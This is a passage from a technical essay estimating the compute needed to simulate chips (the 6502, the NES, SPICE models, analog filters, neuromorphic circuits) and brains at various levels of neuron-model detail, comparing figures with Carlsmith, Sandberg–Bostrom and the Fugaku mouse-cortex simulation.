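Carlsmith's estimate for simulating the V100 allowed one operation per transistor per tick, which for the 6502 would be 3,500 operations. On the assumptions above, perfect6502 needs about 240,000 instructions per tick, some 70 times as many. If it evaluates about as many groups as Wojtowicz's program, it executes over 400 instructions for each. So a real switch-level simulation of the V100 might well need more operations than Carlsmith assumed, unless its programmers found a way to handle each group with far fewer instructions.

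### Emulators that ignore the circuit

Most people who want to run old 6502 software use an instruction-level emulator, a program that reproduces each instruction's effect on the registers and memory without simulating the circuits. Wojtowicz notes that these emulators often run software much faster than the original machine did.

An emulator has to fetch each instruction, jump to the code for it, carry it out, update a few flags and count the ticks. A reasonable guess is that this takes 40 host instructions. At 250,000 6502 instructions per second, emulating one second of the 6502 would then take ten million host instructions, compared with 240 billion for perfect6502, a ratio of 24,000. This ratio doesn't depend on what we count as an operation of the 6502, because both programs run the same software and we measure both in host instructions. If the emulator needed 400 host instructions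 instead of 40, the ratio would still be 2,400.

The emulator saves this much because one of its steps replaces four ticks of the circuit, or over 2,000 groups. Simulating at a higher level isn't always faster. In Li's project, AprVisual, about 98.9% of the simulated circuitry can be reduced to logic and registers, but simulating it in that form was no faster. According to the AprVisual website, versions that compiled the circuit into code in advance were three to six times slower than the switch-level simulator, because they recomputed everything on each half tick. The switch-level simulator updates only what has changed, usually a few hundred of the 14,700 wires.

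Some old programs rely on undocumented features or the exact timing of the hardware. Wojtowicz points out that an emulator's author has to find these cases and write special code for them. A switch-level simulation reproduces many of them even if no one has noticed them.

### Pong and the Nintendo Entertainment System

The original *Pong* has no processor, only a circuit of simple logic chips that moves a ball and two bats. A program called DICE simulates these chips individually, and Wojtowicz reports that it runs *Pong* at nearly full speed on a 3 GHz PC. The slowdown is about 1, but the overhead is still large. Suppose a program written directly for the PC updated the ball and bats 60 times per second, using 1,000 instructions each time. It would need 60,000 instructions per second, not counting the drawing. If DICE keeps one core busy at one instruction per tick, it uses 3 billion per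 second, about 50,000 times as many.

Li's simulator covers most of a Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), including its picture chip and a processor built around a 6502. These two chips and a few smaller parts have about 26,800 transistors. The console's shared clock drives both chips. It changes 43 million times per second on the real machine and 136,000 times per second in the simulation, so the simulation runs about 316 times slower. Two other simulators that use the same chip designs reached about 24,000 and 54,000 changes per second on Li's computer.

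Li also counted host instructions with his processor's built-in counters, so this overhead doesn't depend on a guess about the host. He reports 104,400 instructions per clock change. At the simulation speed he measured, his processor's top clock speed allows only about 78,000, so the count probably includes some startup work. The console's processor ticks once every 24 changes, which gives roughly two million host instructions per tick. The picture chip probably accounts for most of them, since it has more transistors and ticks three times as often. If the instruction count were proportional to the number of transistors, a 6502 alone would take 240,000 to 330,000 instructions per tick, close to the estimate for perfect6502. Li published these results himself and used AI tools extensively, but he required every version of the simulator to reproduce the same final state for every wire.

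He saved the most by proving in advance that about a fifth of the checks could never change anything and leaving them out. Approximations didn't work. When he stopped the repetition early, leaving out only the last fraction of a percent of the activity, the simulation went wrong within 1,000 clock changes. With stricter limits, the simulated processor lost its place in the program before the first picture was complete. Running the two main chips on separate processor cores made the simulation about 15 times slower, because each half tick involves so little work that the cores spent most of their time waiting for each other.

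### What switches leave out

A switch-level simulation has no voltages between high and low, and no delays within a half tick. On a real chip, charge on a floating wire fades, so chips that store bits this way tend to have a minimum clock speed, as NESdev explains. In the simulation the charge never fades, so the browser version can run at one tick per second, or stop for an hour, without losing any stored bits. The NES picture chip produces its video signal by tapping different voltages along a wire. The simulator can't represent those voltages, so the people who prepared the netlist disconnected parts of that circuit.

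Undocumented instructions show some of what the simulator leaves out. The 6502 reads each instruction as a number from 0 to 255, and its designers defined 151 of them. The other numbers still switch on parts of the chip, sometimes in combinations that no official instruction uses. Two parts may then drive the same wire, one toward high voltage and the other toward low. On a real chip, the resulting voltage depends on the strengths of the transistors and can fall between high and low. The simulator sets any group of connected wires that touches ground to low. The closure equation fails for these instructions because two real chips can start with the same bits and end with different ones.

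Ingo Korb tested the FPGA version in a Commodore disk drive with a standard set of test programs. It passed on every official instruction and failed on 16 unofficial ones. NESdev had expected this, because those instructions cause essentially analog behavior. Steil calls perfect6502 exact to the half tick. That is probably true for official instructions, but his program uses the same kind of switches as the FPGA version, so it may also get some unofficial ones wrong.

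The best-known case is instruction 8B (in base 16), also called XAA. It came up in *Transistor level emulation*, a forum thread in which the user zeroone asked whether Visual6502 simulated any analog characteristics. Lidnariq, another user, replied that it didn't, and that the point of digital design is to make it safe to ignore them. Lidnariq doubted that simulating every voltage in the chip would be useful, and suggested finding the few places where voltages matter and using a program such as SPICE to simulate only those.

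## Circuit simulation: solving the equations of analog electronics

SPICE calculates the voltages and currents in a circuit as they change over time. Donald Pederson, Larry Nagel, Richard Newton and others developed it at the University of California, Berkeley, and announced it in 1973. Engineers still use programs descended from it to check chips before manufacturing them, and a run can take days or weeks. In *SPICE2*, Kapre (2010) counted the operations in each part of the calculation to find ways to speed it up. We can use these counts to estimate how much computation simulating the 6502 this way would take. We can also compare the 6502 with analog circuits, which compute with the voltages themselves.

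### How SPICE works

Kapre explains the method with a small circuit. A voltage source drives current through a resistor to a node, a point where several components meet. From there, a diode and a capacitor both lead to ground. A diode conducts well in only one direction, and a capacitor stores charge. To find the voltage V at the node, SPICE goes through these steps:

1. It writes down the current balance. The current that arrives through the resistor has to equal the current that leaves through the diode and the capacitor. This is Kirchhoff's current law, and every node in a circuit adds one such equation.
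2. It guesses V and evaluates each component. The diode's current is I_s(e^(V/v_j) − 1), where I_s and v_j are constants. SPICE replaces this curve with the straight line that touches it at the guess.
3. It replaces the capacitor with a straight line too, using the voltage and current from the previous time step: I = (2C/δt)(V − V_old) − I_old, where C is the capacitance and δt the length of the step.
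4. All the equations are now linear. SPICE collects them in the form Ax = b, where x lists the unknown voltages and currents, and solves them together.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 from the new voltages until they stop changing, then advances the time by δt and starts again.

Suppose the source supplies 3 volts, the resistor is 1,000 ohms, I_s is 10^-14 amperes and v_j is 0.026 volts. If we leave out the capacitor and start from a guess of 0.7 volts, the next three values are 0.6862, 0.6810 and 0.6804. SPICE typically accepts a voltage when its last change is less than one microvolt plus a thousandth of the voltage, so here the voltage passes this test after three rounds. Kapre's benchmark circuits also needed three rounds per time step on average.

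SPICE adjusts the length of its time steps during a simulation. It takes short steps while voltages change quickly and longer ones while they change little, as in a digital chip between clock ticks.

### The work in one round

Evaluating transistors is usually most of the work. Engineers have written many sets of equations for them, and newer sets include more physical effects because smaller transistors are harder to describe. Kapre wrote a compiler that simplifies these equations by precomputing whatever stays constant for a given manufacturing process. The table adds up his counts of additions, multiplications, divisions, square roots, exponentials and logarithms, treating each as one operation.

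| Transistor model | Typical use | Operations as written | Operations after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| mos1 | Separate transistors | 233 | 68 |
| mos3 | Chips with features of 1–2 micrometres or larger | 336 | 155 |
| bsim3 | Later chips | 1,826 | 1,048 |
| bsim4 | Later chips | 2,879 | 642 |
| psp | Radio-frequency circuits | 14,892 | 3,970 |

The most detailed model takes nearly 60 times as many operations as the simplest, although both describe one transistor at one moment.

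Each component connects to only a few others, so about 99% of the entries in A are zero, and skipping them reduces the work of solving the linear equations. One of Kapre's benchmarks, a logic circuit called s298, has 1,801 equations and takes about 40,000 operations to solve. A program that processed the zeros too would need about four billion.

This balance changes when engineers include parasitics, the small resistances and capacitances of the wiring. Without parasitics, Kapre measured 2,005 seconds for evaluating transistors and 1,082 seconds for solving equations in the largest of three memory circuits, or 51 minutes in total. With parasitics, evaluating transistors took 2,597 seconds and solving equations took 99,487 seconds, or more than 28 hours in total, although the circuit stored the same data.

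Counts of floating-point operations also understate the host's work. Only 20 to 40% of the instructions in Kapre's runs were floating-point operations, and most of the rest computed addresses and fetched data. Kapre's FPGA design ran SPICE 2.8 times faster on average than an ordinary processor, a much smaller gain than FPGAs gave in simulating the 6502's switches. The gain was smaller partly because many operations in solving the equations have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

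### An estimate for the 6502

For a first estimate of the compute needed to simulate the whole 6502 in real time, we can multiply round numbers: 3,500 transistors, 500 operations per evaluation, three rounds per time step, 200 time steps per clock tick and a million ticks per second. This gives about 10^15 FLOP/s. We calculated this figure from assumptions rather than measuring it in a run, but we can replace several of them with better ones.

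The 6502's transistors were several micrometres long, so the mos3 transistor model should describe them well, and the simpler mos1 model may be good enough. The chip has 1,704 wires, about as many as the benchmark circuit s298 has equations, so each round of solving for its voltages should take around 40,000 operations. Kapre's average supports the estimate of three rounds.

The number of time steps is harder to estimate. The switch-level simulation needs 20 to 36 passes per tick. If SPICE needs five to ten time steps to follow the voltages through each pass, a tick takes 100 to 360 steps.

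| Transistor model | Operations per round | FLOP/s at 100 steps per tick | At 200 steps | At 360 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mos1 | 280,000 | 8 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 |
| mos3 | 580,000 | 2 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^14 |
| bsim3 | 3.7 million | 1 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 |
| psp | 14 million | 4 × 10^15 | 8 × 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^16 |

The estimates in the table span a factor of about 180, mostly because they use different transistor models. The two models that suit the chip give between 8 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, somewhat below the first estimate.

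With mos3 and 200 steps, SPICE needs 350 million floating-point operations per tick. Including its other instructions, it does several thousand times the work of the switch-level simulation. One core of the processor Kapre used could perform at most 6.25 billion floating-point operations per second, so it would need at least 16 hours to simulate one second of the 6502. In practice it would take much longer, because that processor reached only about 2% of its peak speed when solving the equations.

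The estimate could be too low or too high. *The MOnSter 6502* project, which built a large working copy of the chip from separate components, notes that the original used depletion-mode transistors where the copy uses resistors. The count of 3,500 may leave out these transistors, which SPICE would also have to evaluate. The estimate could be too high because it assumes that SPICE evaluates every transistor in every round. Some simulators skip the inactive parts of a circuit, which make up most of a chip like this.

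A simulation of a smaller processor provides a rough check on the estimate above. F35idk's *spice-cpu* simulates an 8-bit processor with 14 instructions and 16 bytes each of data and program memory. Its default program finds the greatest common divisor of 12 and 36. An instruction-level emulator gives the same results, and F35idk says it runs about a million times faster. For the 6502, the estimate implies a ratio closer to 100 million, if an emulator needs about ten million host instructions per simulated second. The 6502 is a larger circuit, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. F35idk's emulator may be inefficient. SPICE may also need fewer time steps than the estimate assumes, in which case the true ratio for the 6502 could be ten or more times lower.

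### A Moog filter in 14 operations, 89 or 7,800

Robert Moog's ladder filter, a circuit in his synthesizers from the 1960s, removes the high frequencies from a sound. It has four stages, each with a pair of transistors and a capacitor. A resonance control feeds part of the output back to the input, which emphasises frequencies near the cutoff.

A transistor of the kind Moog used passes a current that grows exponentially with the voltage across its input. When two of them share a fixed total current, the difference between their currents follows a tanh curve, which is nearly straight for small voltages and flattens out for large ones. Each capacitor's voltage changes at a rate proportional to the difference between two such currents:

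dv_k/dt = ω [tanh(v_(k−1)) − tanh(v_k)], for k = 1 to 4

Here v_k is the voltage of stage k, measured in units of about 52 millivolts, and ω sets the cutoff frequency. The first stage receives v_0 = v_in − r v_4, where r is the amount of feedback. These four equations model only the combined effect of each pair of transistors.

Huovilainen (2004), in *Non-linear Digital Implementation of the Moog Ladder Filter*, derived a differential equation from the circuit and solved it with Euler's method. In its simplest form, each step of that method is

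new v_k = v_k + g [tanh(v_(k−1)) − tanh(v_k)]

where g is ω times the length of the step. Each stage takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition. The feedback takes two more operations, which makes 14, and there are five values of tanh to calculate. If each tanh takes 15 operations, a step takes 89. In a note quoted on *Moog Filter* (2005), a page of shared code, Huovilainen explains that his version also delays the feedback by half a sample, corrects the remaining errors in tuning and resonance with polynomials, and needs at least twice the usual sample rate. At twice the CD rate of 44,100 samples per second, 89 operations per step come to about 8 million FLOP/s.

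A SPICE simulation of the filter has to include the transistors in the ladder and those that supply its current and amplify its output. Suppose there are 20 altogether. Kapre's count for a simple model of this type of transistor is 71 operations, including two exponentials. If an exponential also takes 15 operations, the count rises to 99. Solving the equations of a circuit this small takes about 600. With three rounds, one time step takes

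3 × (20 × 99 + 600) ≈ 7,800 operations

The table leaves out the polynomials and runs all three programs at 88,200 steps per second.

| Program | What it reproduces | Operations per step | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter, without tanh | The response to quiet sounds | 14 | 1.2 million |
| Ladder equations with tanh | Distortion of loud sounds as well | 89 | 8 million |
| SPICE | The voltages and currents of every transistor | 7,800 | 690 million |

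SPICE takes about 90 times as much work as the ladder equations, or 900 times if it needs steps ten times shorter. Both overheads are small compared with the 6502's. The filter's tanh curves come directly from its transistors and produce distortion that musicians want, so a good program has to keep much of the physics.

The overhead is larger for an analog circuit that hides the physics of its transistors. An op-amp integrator outputs the running total of its input voltage over time. An op-amp is an amplifier that typically contains around 20 transistors, and the integrator adds a resistor and a capacitor. Its designers arranged the transistors so that the output depends almost entirely on those two components:

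dV_out/dt = −V_in / RC

A program needs one multiplication and one addition per step. On the same assumptions as before, SPICE needs about 7,800 operations, an overhead of about 3,900 times. The two circuits have a similar number of transistors, but their overheads differ because they differ in how much of the transistors' behaviour affects the output.

In *A nonlinear digital model of the EMS VCS3 voltage-controlled filter*, Civolani and Fontana (2008) similarly modeled the filter of another early synthesizer. They derived nonlinear equations from the circuit and solved them numerically. They then compared the results with a simulation of the same structure in PSpice, a commercial version of SPICE, before running the filter in real time.

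### Operations that physics supplies

Sarpeshkar has argued that analog computation can be efficient because the physics of a circuit performs useful operations, such as addition on a single wire, with almost no extra resources. In the ladder filter, a pair of transistors computes a tanh and a capacitor adds up changes over time. *The impact of cells on electronics design*, an article in New Electronics, describes how he has applied the idea to biology by treating the chemistry of cells as a kind of analog circuit.

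These savings don't necessarily make a simulation computationally demanding. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Is Analog Computing?*, analog hardware is attractive for AI because neural networks consist largely of multiplications and additions. In a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 resistors, each resistor multiplies a voltage by a fixed number to give a current, and the wires add the currents. The grid performs about two million operations at once. A program that calculates only the sums also needs about two million operations, so it has no overhead, although it may run much more slowly and use more energy.

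In some proposed circuits, the circuit equations are the computation. *KirchhoffNet* (2023) describes a neural network that uses Kirchhoff's current law, instead of the usual separate layers, to pass information along. The paper reports strong results on tasks including image classification, and argues that an analog chip could run the network quickly regardless of its number of parameters. A program would still have to solve the equations to get the result, so SPICE would add overhead only by simulating the transistors used to implement them.

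Analog computation loses its advantage when it needs high precision. If a wire carries up to 1 volt, distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits) requires steps of about 4 millivolts, so the noise has to stay below that. For 16 bits, the steps shrink to 15 microvolts. Two wires carrying 8 bits each can carry the same 16 bits and tolerate much more noise. For this reason, *Analog Versus Digital* (Sarpeshkar, 1998) concludes that the most efficient systems mix analog and digital methods and spread information over many wires, each with a moderate signal-to-noise ratio. The paper suggests that the brain probably works this way, and that this helps explain how it runs on about 12 watts.

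If he is right, the voltage on any one of the brain's "wires" carries limited information, and much of the computation needed to simulate it to the nearest microvolt goes into digits that noise would erase. But his argument extrapolates from electronics, so we can't use it to identify those digits.

### How much error is acceptable?

Digital gates remove small differences in their inputs, but analog circuits pass them on. The exact temperature of a transistor, its slight mismatch with its neighbour and the capacitance of a nearby wire all change the output of the Moog filter a little. No boundary separates the physics that carries the signal from the rest, so a program can leave out a detail only if someone accepts the resulting error.

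Replacing the tanh in the ladder equations with a straight line changes the current by only 0.3% when the voltage across a pair of transistors is 5 millivolts, but makes it 31% too high at 52 millivolts. The 14-operation filter, which uses the straight line, is therefore accurate for quiet sounds and badly wrong for loud ones. Analog circuits aren't rated in operations per second, as graphics chips are, so the overhead of simulating one depends on which program counts as a good enough replacement for it. For the ladder filter, the overhead of SPICE is 560 if the straight line is accurate enough and 90 if it isn't.

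The acceptable error also depends on how long the simulation runs. Real op-amps behave as if a small extra voltage, the offset, were always present at the input. In an integrator with RC equal to one second, an offset of 1 millivolt adds 1 millivolt to the output every second. Leaving the offset out of a simulation is acceptable for a second or two, but after 1,000 seconds the error is 1 volt. In the Moog filter, old errors usually fade as the capacitors discharge, so the same offset would cause a much smaller error.

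Tolerating more error reduces the work SPICE has to do. Kapre describes a rule in which the length of a time step is proportional to the square root of the allowed error, so accepting 100 times as much error per step makes the steps ten times longer and reduces the work tenfold. Other simulators save work by looking up transistor currents in a table instead of calculating them, or by replacing curves with a few straight lines. SILCA, one of the simulators Kapre reviews, ran about seven times faster by combining such shortcuts. Even the parts of the 6502 that Monta didn't convert to logic needed only about 48 voltage levels, according to NESdev.

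### Simulating circuits that imitate neurons

Engineers working on BrainScaleS, a family of chips from Heidelberg University, need more detail because they must check whether their circuits will work. The chips imitate neurons with analog circuits, which *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) calls physical modelling. The voltages in the circuits follow the same kind of equations as those in a neuron, so the chip doesn't have to calculate them numerically. The wafer-sized system in that paper runs 10,000 times faster than biological neurons.

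Simulating such a circuit takes far more computation than simulating the neuron model it implements. An integrate-and-fire neuron takes around five operations per time step. If a circuit that implements it has 100 transistors, evaluating them with the simplified BSIM4 equations and three rounds per step takes 190,000 operations, nearly 40,000 times as many.

A later chip, BrainScaleS-2, has 512 neurons, about 130,000 synapses and two general-purpose processors (*Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System*, 2020). If each synapse had ten transistors, simulating the synapses alone would take 2.5 billion operations per time step. At the peak speed of one core of Kapre's processor, a million time steps would take more than four days.

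The engineers also have to repeat their simulations, because manufacturing leaves small random differences between transistors that are identical in the design, and these can make two analog neurons with the same settings behave differently. *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) describes Monte Carlo simulations, which run a circuit many times with random variations in its components. The engineers can test parts individually, but checking a complete design is harder because errors spread from one part to the next and the settings depend on one another. They also use simulation to practise calibration, the adjustment of each circuit's settings, before manufacturing. For someone running a neural network on the finished chip, most of the differences between transistors are a nuisance to correct by calibration.

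### Models fitted to audio circuits

Developers of audio software try to reproduce the sound of old equipment with as little computation as possible. *A Comparison of Virtual Analog Modelling Techniques for Desktop and Embedded Implementations* (2020) applies several methods to the Klon Centaur, a guitar pedal. Nodal analysis, which uses current-balance equations as SPICE does, is simple and efficient for circuits without diodes or transistors, but typically has to recompute much of the model when the player turns a knob. Wave digital filters, which Alfred Fettweis developed in the 1970s, describe each component by the waves that enter and leave it, so the programmer can connect components in series or parallel and change them separately.

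Both methods start from the circuit diagram, but a surrogate model can learn from recordings of a device's input and output. *Differentiable Black-box and Gray-box Modeling of Nonlinear Audio Effects* (2025) covers two kinds of surrogate. A black-box model is a general neural network with no built-in information about the device. A gray-box model has a structure chosen by its designer, such as a filter followed by distortion, and training sets only its parameters.

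A surrogate may do more computation than the job requires. A small black-box network with 20 LSTM units, a common type that carries information forward from one audio sample to the next, needs about 3,400 multiplications and additions per sample, not counting its nonlinear functions. The ladder equations need 178 at twice the sample rate. If the network matched the Moog filter closely enough, it would prove that 3,400 operations per sample are enough, but its users couldn't tell from the network alone that another program could do the job with a twentieth of the work. The same caution applies to networks that neuroscientists fit to detailed models of neurons.

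## Brain simulations: what each level of detail costs

We estimated the computation needed to simulate a circuit by multiplying the number of parts by the time steps per second, the operations per update and the number of repetitions. The same calculation works for neurons. The choice of neuron model determines all four numbers, and for a whole brain the result can differ by a factor of 100 million or more between commonly used models.

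### From a threshold unit to the Hodgkin–Huxley equations

Carlsmith multiplies the number of neurons in a brain, 10^11, by the FLOP/s needed to simulate each one. The neuron model on his list that needs the least computation is the ReLU of artificial neural networks, which outputs the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. He assigns each neuron one operation every 10 milliseconds, or 100 per second, so the whole brain takes 10^11 × 100 = 10^13 FLOP/s.

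A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich has two equations, one for the voltage v and one for a variable u that slows the neuron down after it fires:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

I is the input. When v reaches 30 millivolts, the program records a spike, sets v to a constant c and adds another constant, d, to u. Different values of a, b, c and d make the neuron fire steadily, in bursts or at a gradually slowing rate. Each one-millisecond step takes 12 additions and multiplications and one comparison, which matches Izhikevich's figure of 13 operations. For the whole brain, this comes to about 10^15 FLOP/s. Izhikevich advised against the simpler integrate-and-fire model because it can't reproduce some common firing patterns, such as gradual slowing.

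Both models need a rule that resets the voltage after a spike. The equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, from experiments on the giant axon of the squid, produce the spike itself:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

The three terms after I are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the largest conductance of that type of channel, and each E is the voltage at which its current stops. The variables m, h and n describe gates in the channels and range from 0 (all closed) to 1 (all open). Each has an equation of its own:

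dm/dt = α_m(V)(1 − m) − β_m(V) m

and similarly for h and n. Here α and β are the rates at which closed gates open and open gates close, and both depend on the voltage. When the voltage rises, m rises quickly, sodium flows in, and the voltage rises further. A moment later h falls, which shuts off the sodium, and n rises, which lets potassium out and brings the voltage back down.

The six formulas for the rates α and β take most of the computation, about 80 operations per step if an exponential counts as ten. Updating the three gates takes 18 operations, and computing the currents and voltage takes another 18. The total of 116 is close to the 120 that Izhikevich gives. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, simulating a neuron takes 1,200 operations per millisecond, and simulating the brain takes about 10^17 FLOP/s. These figures assume that each neuron is a single compartment with no branches.

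The length of the time step can affect the amount of computation more than the equations do. Carlsmith cites work in which networks of integrate-and-fire neurons needed steps of about 0.001 milliseconds to synchronise correctly. At five operations per step, 10^11 of these simple neurons would take 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than the Hodgkin–Huxley neurons above. Chris Eliasmith, who builds integrate-and-fire networks that recognise digits and predict sequences, typically uses steps of one millisecond, which would reduce the requirement to 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

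A program may not have to update every neuron at every step, either. Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that it could collect a neuron's inputs for a while and then work out when the neuron would have fired. Sarpeshkar appears to count 1,200 operations per spike instead of per millisecond. If neurons average one spike per second, counting per spike lowers the estimate for the Hodgkin–Huxley brain from 10^17 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

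These figures all exclude the synapses, for which Carlsmith estimates another 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. There are at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, but he counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, while he counts computation in a neuron at every time step.

### Counting a neuron with branches

A biophysically detailed model repeats the channel equations in every compartment. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute in Seattle, told GeekWire (2025) that a recent model of his had hundreds of compartments per neuron. The following count assumes 500 compartments per neuron, ten types of ion channel per compartment, and two kinds of gate per channel type. In the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, each kind of gate takes about 33 operations per step and each current about five, so each channel type takes about 70 operations and each compartment about 700.

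The program also has to calculate how the compartments change one another's voltages. As in SPICE, this means solving a set of linear equations at every step. Here the equations take little work to solve, because the branches of a neuron form a tree with no loops. The program can start at the tips, work inward to the cell body and go back out again, which takes perhaps ten operations per compartment. This sequence is poorly suited to a graphics processor, which is fast only when it can do many things at once. In an abstract for the conference CNS 2026, the developers of the simulator Neulite describe a special scheduling method they implemented for this step.

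With steps of 0.025 milliseconds, a common choice, there are 40 steps per millisecond:

500 × 700 × 40 = 14 million operations per millisecond

A few thousand synapses at ten operations each would add about a tenth. For 10^11 neurons, the total is about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

| Neuron model | Variables per neuron | Operations per millisecond | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0.1 | 10^13 |
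| Izhikevich | 2 | 13 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 4 | 1,200 | 10^17 |
| 500 compartments, direct count | 10,500 | 14 million | 10^21 |
| Detailed neuron, Carlsmith's tentative figure | thousands | 10 billion | 10^24 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of about 700. Carlsmith's figure is for a well-known model of a large neuron from the cortex, which Hay and colleagues published in 2011. He based it on a neural network that other researchers had trained to imitate the model, not on a count of the model's equations. The network takes about 10 million operations per millisecond. The researchers had reported that it ran about 2,000 times faster than the original, so he multiplied that number of operations by roughly 1,000. He calls the result very loose and puts a question mark after it.

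The weak point is that 2,000 is a ratio of running times, not operation counts. A neural network consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions in large blocks, which modern hardware does at close to its top speed, while the detailed model consists of exponentials and short chains of dependent steps. If the hardware running the network did 1,000 times as many operations per second as the hardware running the detailed model, the two programs would need similar numbers of operations. The direct count suggests something like this, since 14 million is close to 10 million. Even a larger model, with 2,000 compartments and 20 channel types in each, would take about 110 million operations per millisecond, about 90 times fewer than Carlsmith's figure.

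### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

An actual simulation gives a better check. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland published the best-known early simulation with detailed neurons. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram et al., 2015) describes this simulation of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The simulated tissue reproduced a range of laboratory measurements, including a switch between synchronised and unsynchronised firing, but it wasn't connected to a body or a task.

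In November 2025, a Japanese and American team that included Arkhipov presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on Fugaku and took up to 32 seconds for each simulated second. Arkhipov told GeekWire that even much smaller simulations with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, cite an estimate that the program performed 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 145,728 of Fugaku's computing nodes. From this we can work out the cost of a neuron:

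7.31 × 10^15 × 32 / 9 million = 2.6 × 10^10 operations per simulated second

That is 26 million FLOP per millisecond per neuron, or 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. This is about twice the direct count and almost 400 times lower than Carlsmith's figure.

The agreement with the direct count is partly luck. Neulite's *Publication*, a page by the simulator's developers, identifies the neurons as "perisomatic" models, with voltage-sensitive channels at the cell body and passive branches. A passive compartment needs only the ten or so operations for its voltage. By the same counting method as before, such a neuron with its 2,900 synapses should take about 1.4 million operations per millisecond. The program used nearly 20 times as many. Either the count omits a lot of necessary work or the program does a lot that is unnecessary, and the published totals don't show which. If the same factor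 of 20 applied to neurons with channels in every compartment, simulating a human brain would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's 10^24 would still be more than 30 times too high.

GeekWire gives Fugaku's rated speed as 442 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so the simulation used less than 2% of it. Multiplying the rated speed by 32 seconds would overestimate the computation needed to simulate a neuron 60-fold, and would give about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP/s for a human brain.

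Arkhipov also said that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, presumably meaning in its memory. With the same computation per neuron and the same 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s, simulating one second of a macaque brain would take about six hours.

According to the Allen Institute (2025), the model covers 86 connected regions. Its synapses don't change with experience, and it has no neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust the behaviour of many neurons at once) and no detailed sensory input. Arkhipov cautioned that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make the model complete or accurate.

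### From metabolism to single molecules

Even detailed neuron models leave out most of a cell's chemistry. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing resources needed to simulate a human brain in real time at successively finer levels of detail.

| Level | What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
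| Spiking network | Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Compartments and ion channels | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10^25 |
| Proteome | Concentrations of proteins as well | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | How proteins combine and change | 10^27 |
| Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell they are | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of each molecule | 10^43 |

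Their estimate of 10^22 for electrophysiology lies between the direct count and the adjusted figure from the mouse cortex. The three rough methods therefore give a range of 10^21 to a few times 10^22 for simulating neurons with ion channels in every compartment. Their estimate for spiking neurons is about 1,000 times higher than Carlsmith's for the Izhikevich model, probably because theirs includes the computation at the synapses.

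Nobody has run a brain-scale simulation with anything near the detail in the lower half of the table, so the figures in those rows come purely from multiplication. They also depend heavily on what the modeller tracks. Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project, has given figures of 10^18 FLOP/s for a simulation at the level of cells and 4 × 10^29 at the level of molecules. His molecular figure is 25 trillion times lower than Sandberg and Bostrom's for single molecules, so he and they must have very different simulations in mind. His figure for cells is more than 1,000 times lower than the direct count, which would make sense if he assumed simpler cells or a simulation slower than real time.

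There is little basis for choosing one row over another. Participants in a 2007 workshop on brain emulation seemed to agree that a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome would be enough, though Carlsmith warns that strong selection effects probably influenced who was there. Even if they were right, the range would be 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Carlsmith also doesn't treat the highest estimate in his table as an upper limit, because a modeller can always add more biophysics.

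### Point neurons at the scale of a human brain

The largest simulations use point neurons. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan and colleagues at IBM, 2009) simulated 1.6 billion neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has, on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. The simulation ran about 640 times slower than real time when the neurons averaged one spike per second. The network had synapses that could learn, and it produced rhythmic waves of activity, but it didn't reproduce any of a cat's behavior.

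Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, ran a network of 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 graphics processors of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. News reports about this work in late 2025 announced a simulation of the human cortex. Futurism wrote that a team had shown that a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could run on JUPITER, a German supercomputer that was then the fourth fastest in the world. The network run on Leonardo had about a hundredth as many neurons.

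They estimated the memory needed for larger networks by starting four processes on a single node, having each build its share of the network as if all the other processes were running, and measuring how much memory this took. They did not simulate any neurons firing in these larger networks. They estimated that all of Leonardo could hold about a tenth of the connections in a human cortex, and that JUPITER, with newer processors and nearly twice as many nodes, could hold a network of the same order of magnitude as the cortex.

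The network simulated on Leonardo has no realistic anatomy. It has one excitatory and one inhibitory population, any neuron can connect to any other, and the neurons fire about eight times per second. Thomas Nowotny, a researcher at the University of Sussex, said of the prospect of running such networks at full size, "We can't actually build brains." Markus Diesmann, a co-author of the paper, expects large networks to behave qualitatively differently from small ones, which would be a reason to run one even without realistic anatomy.

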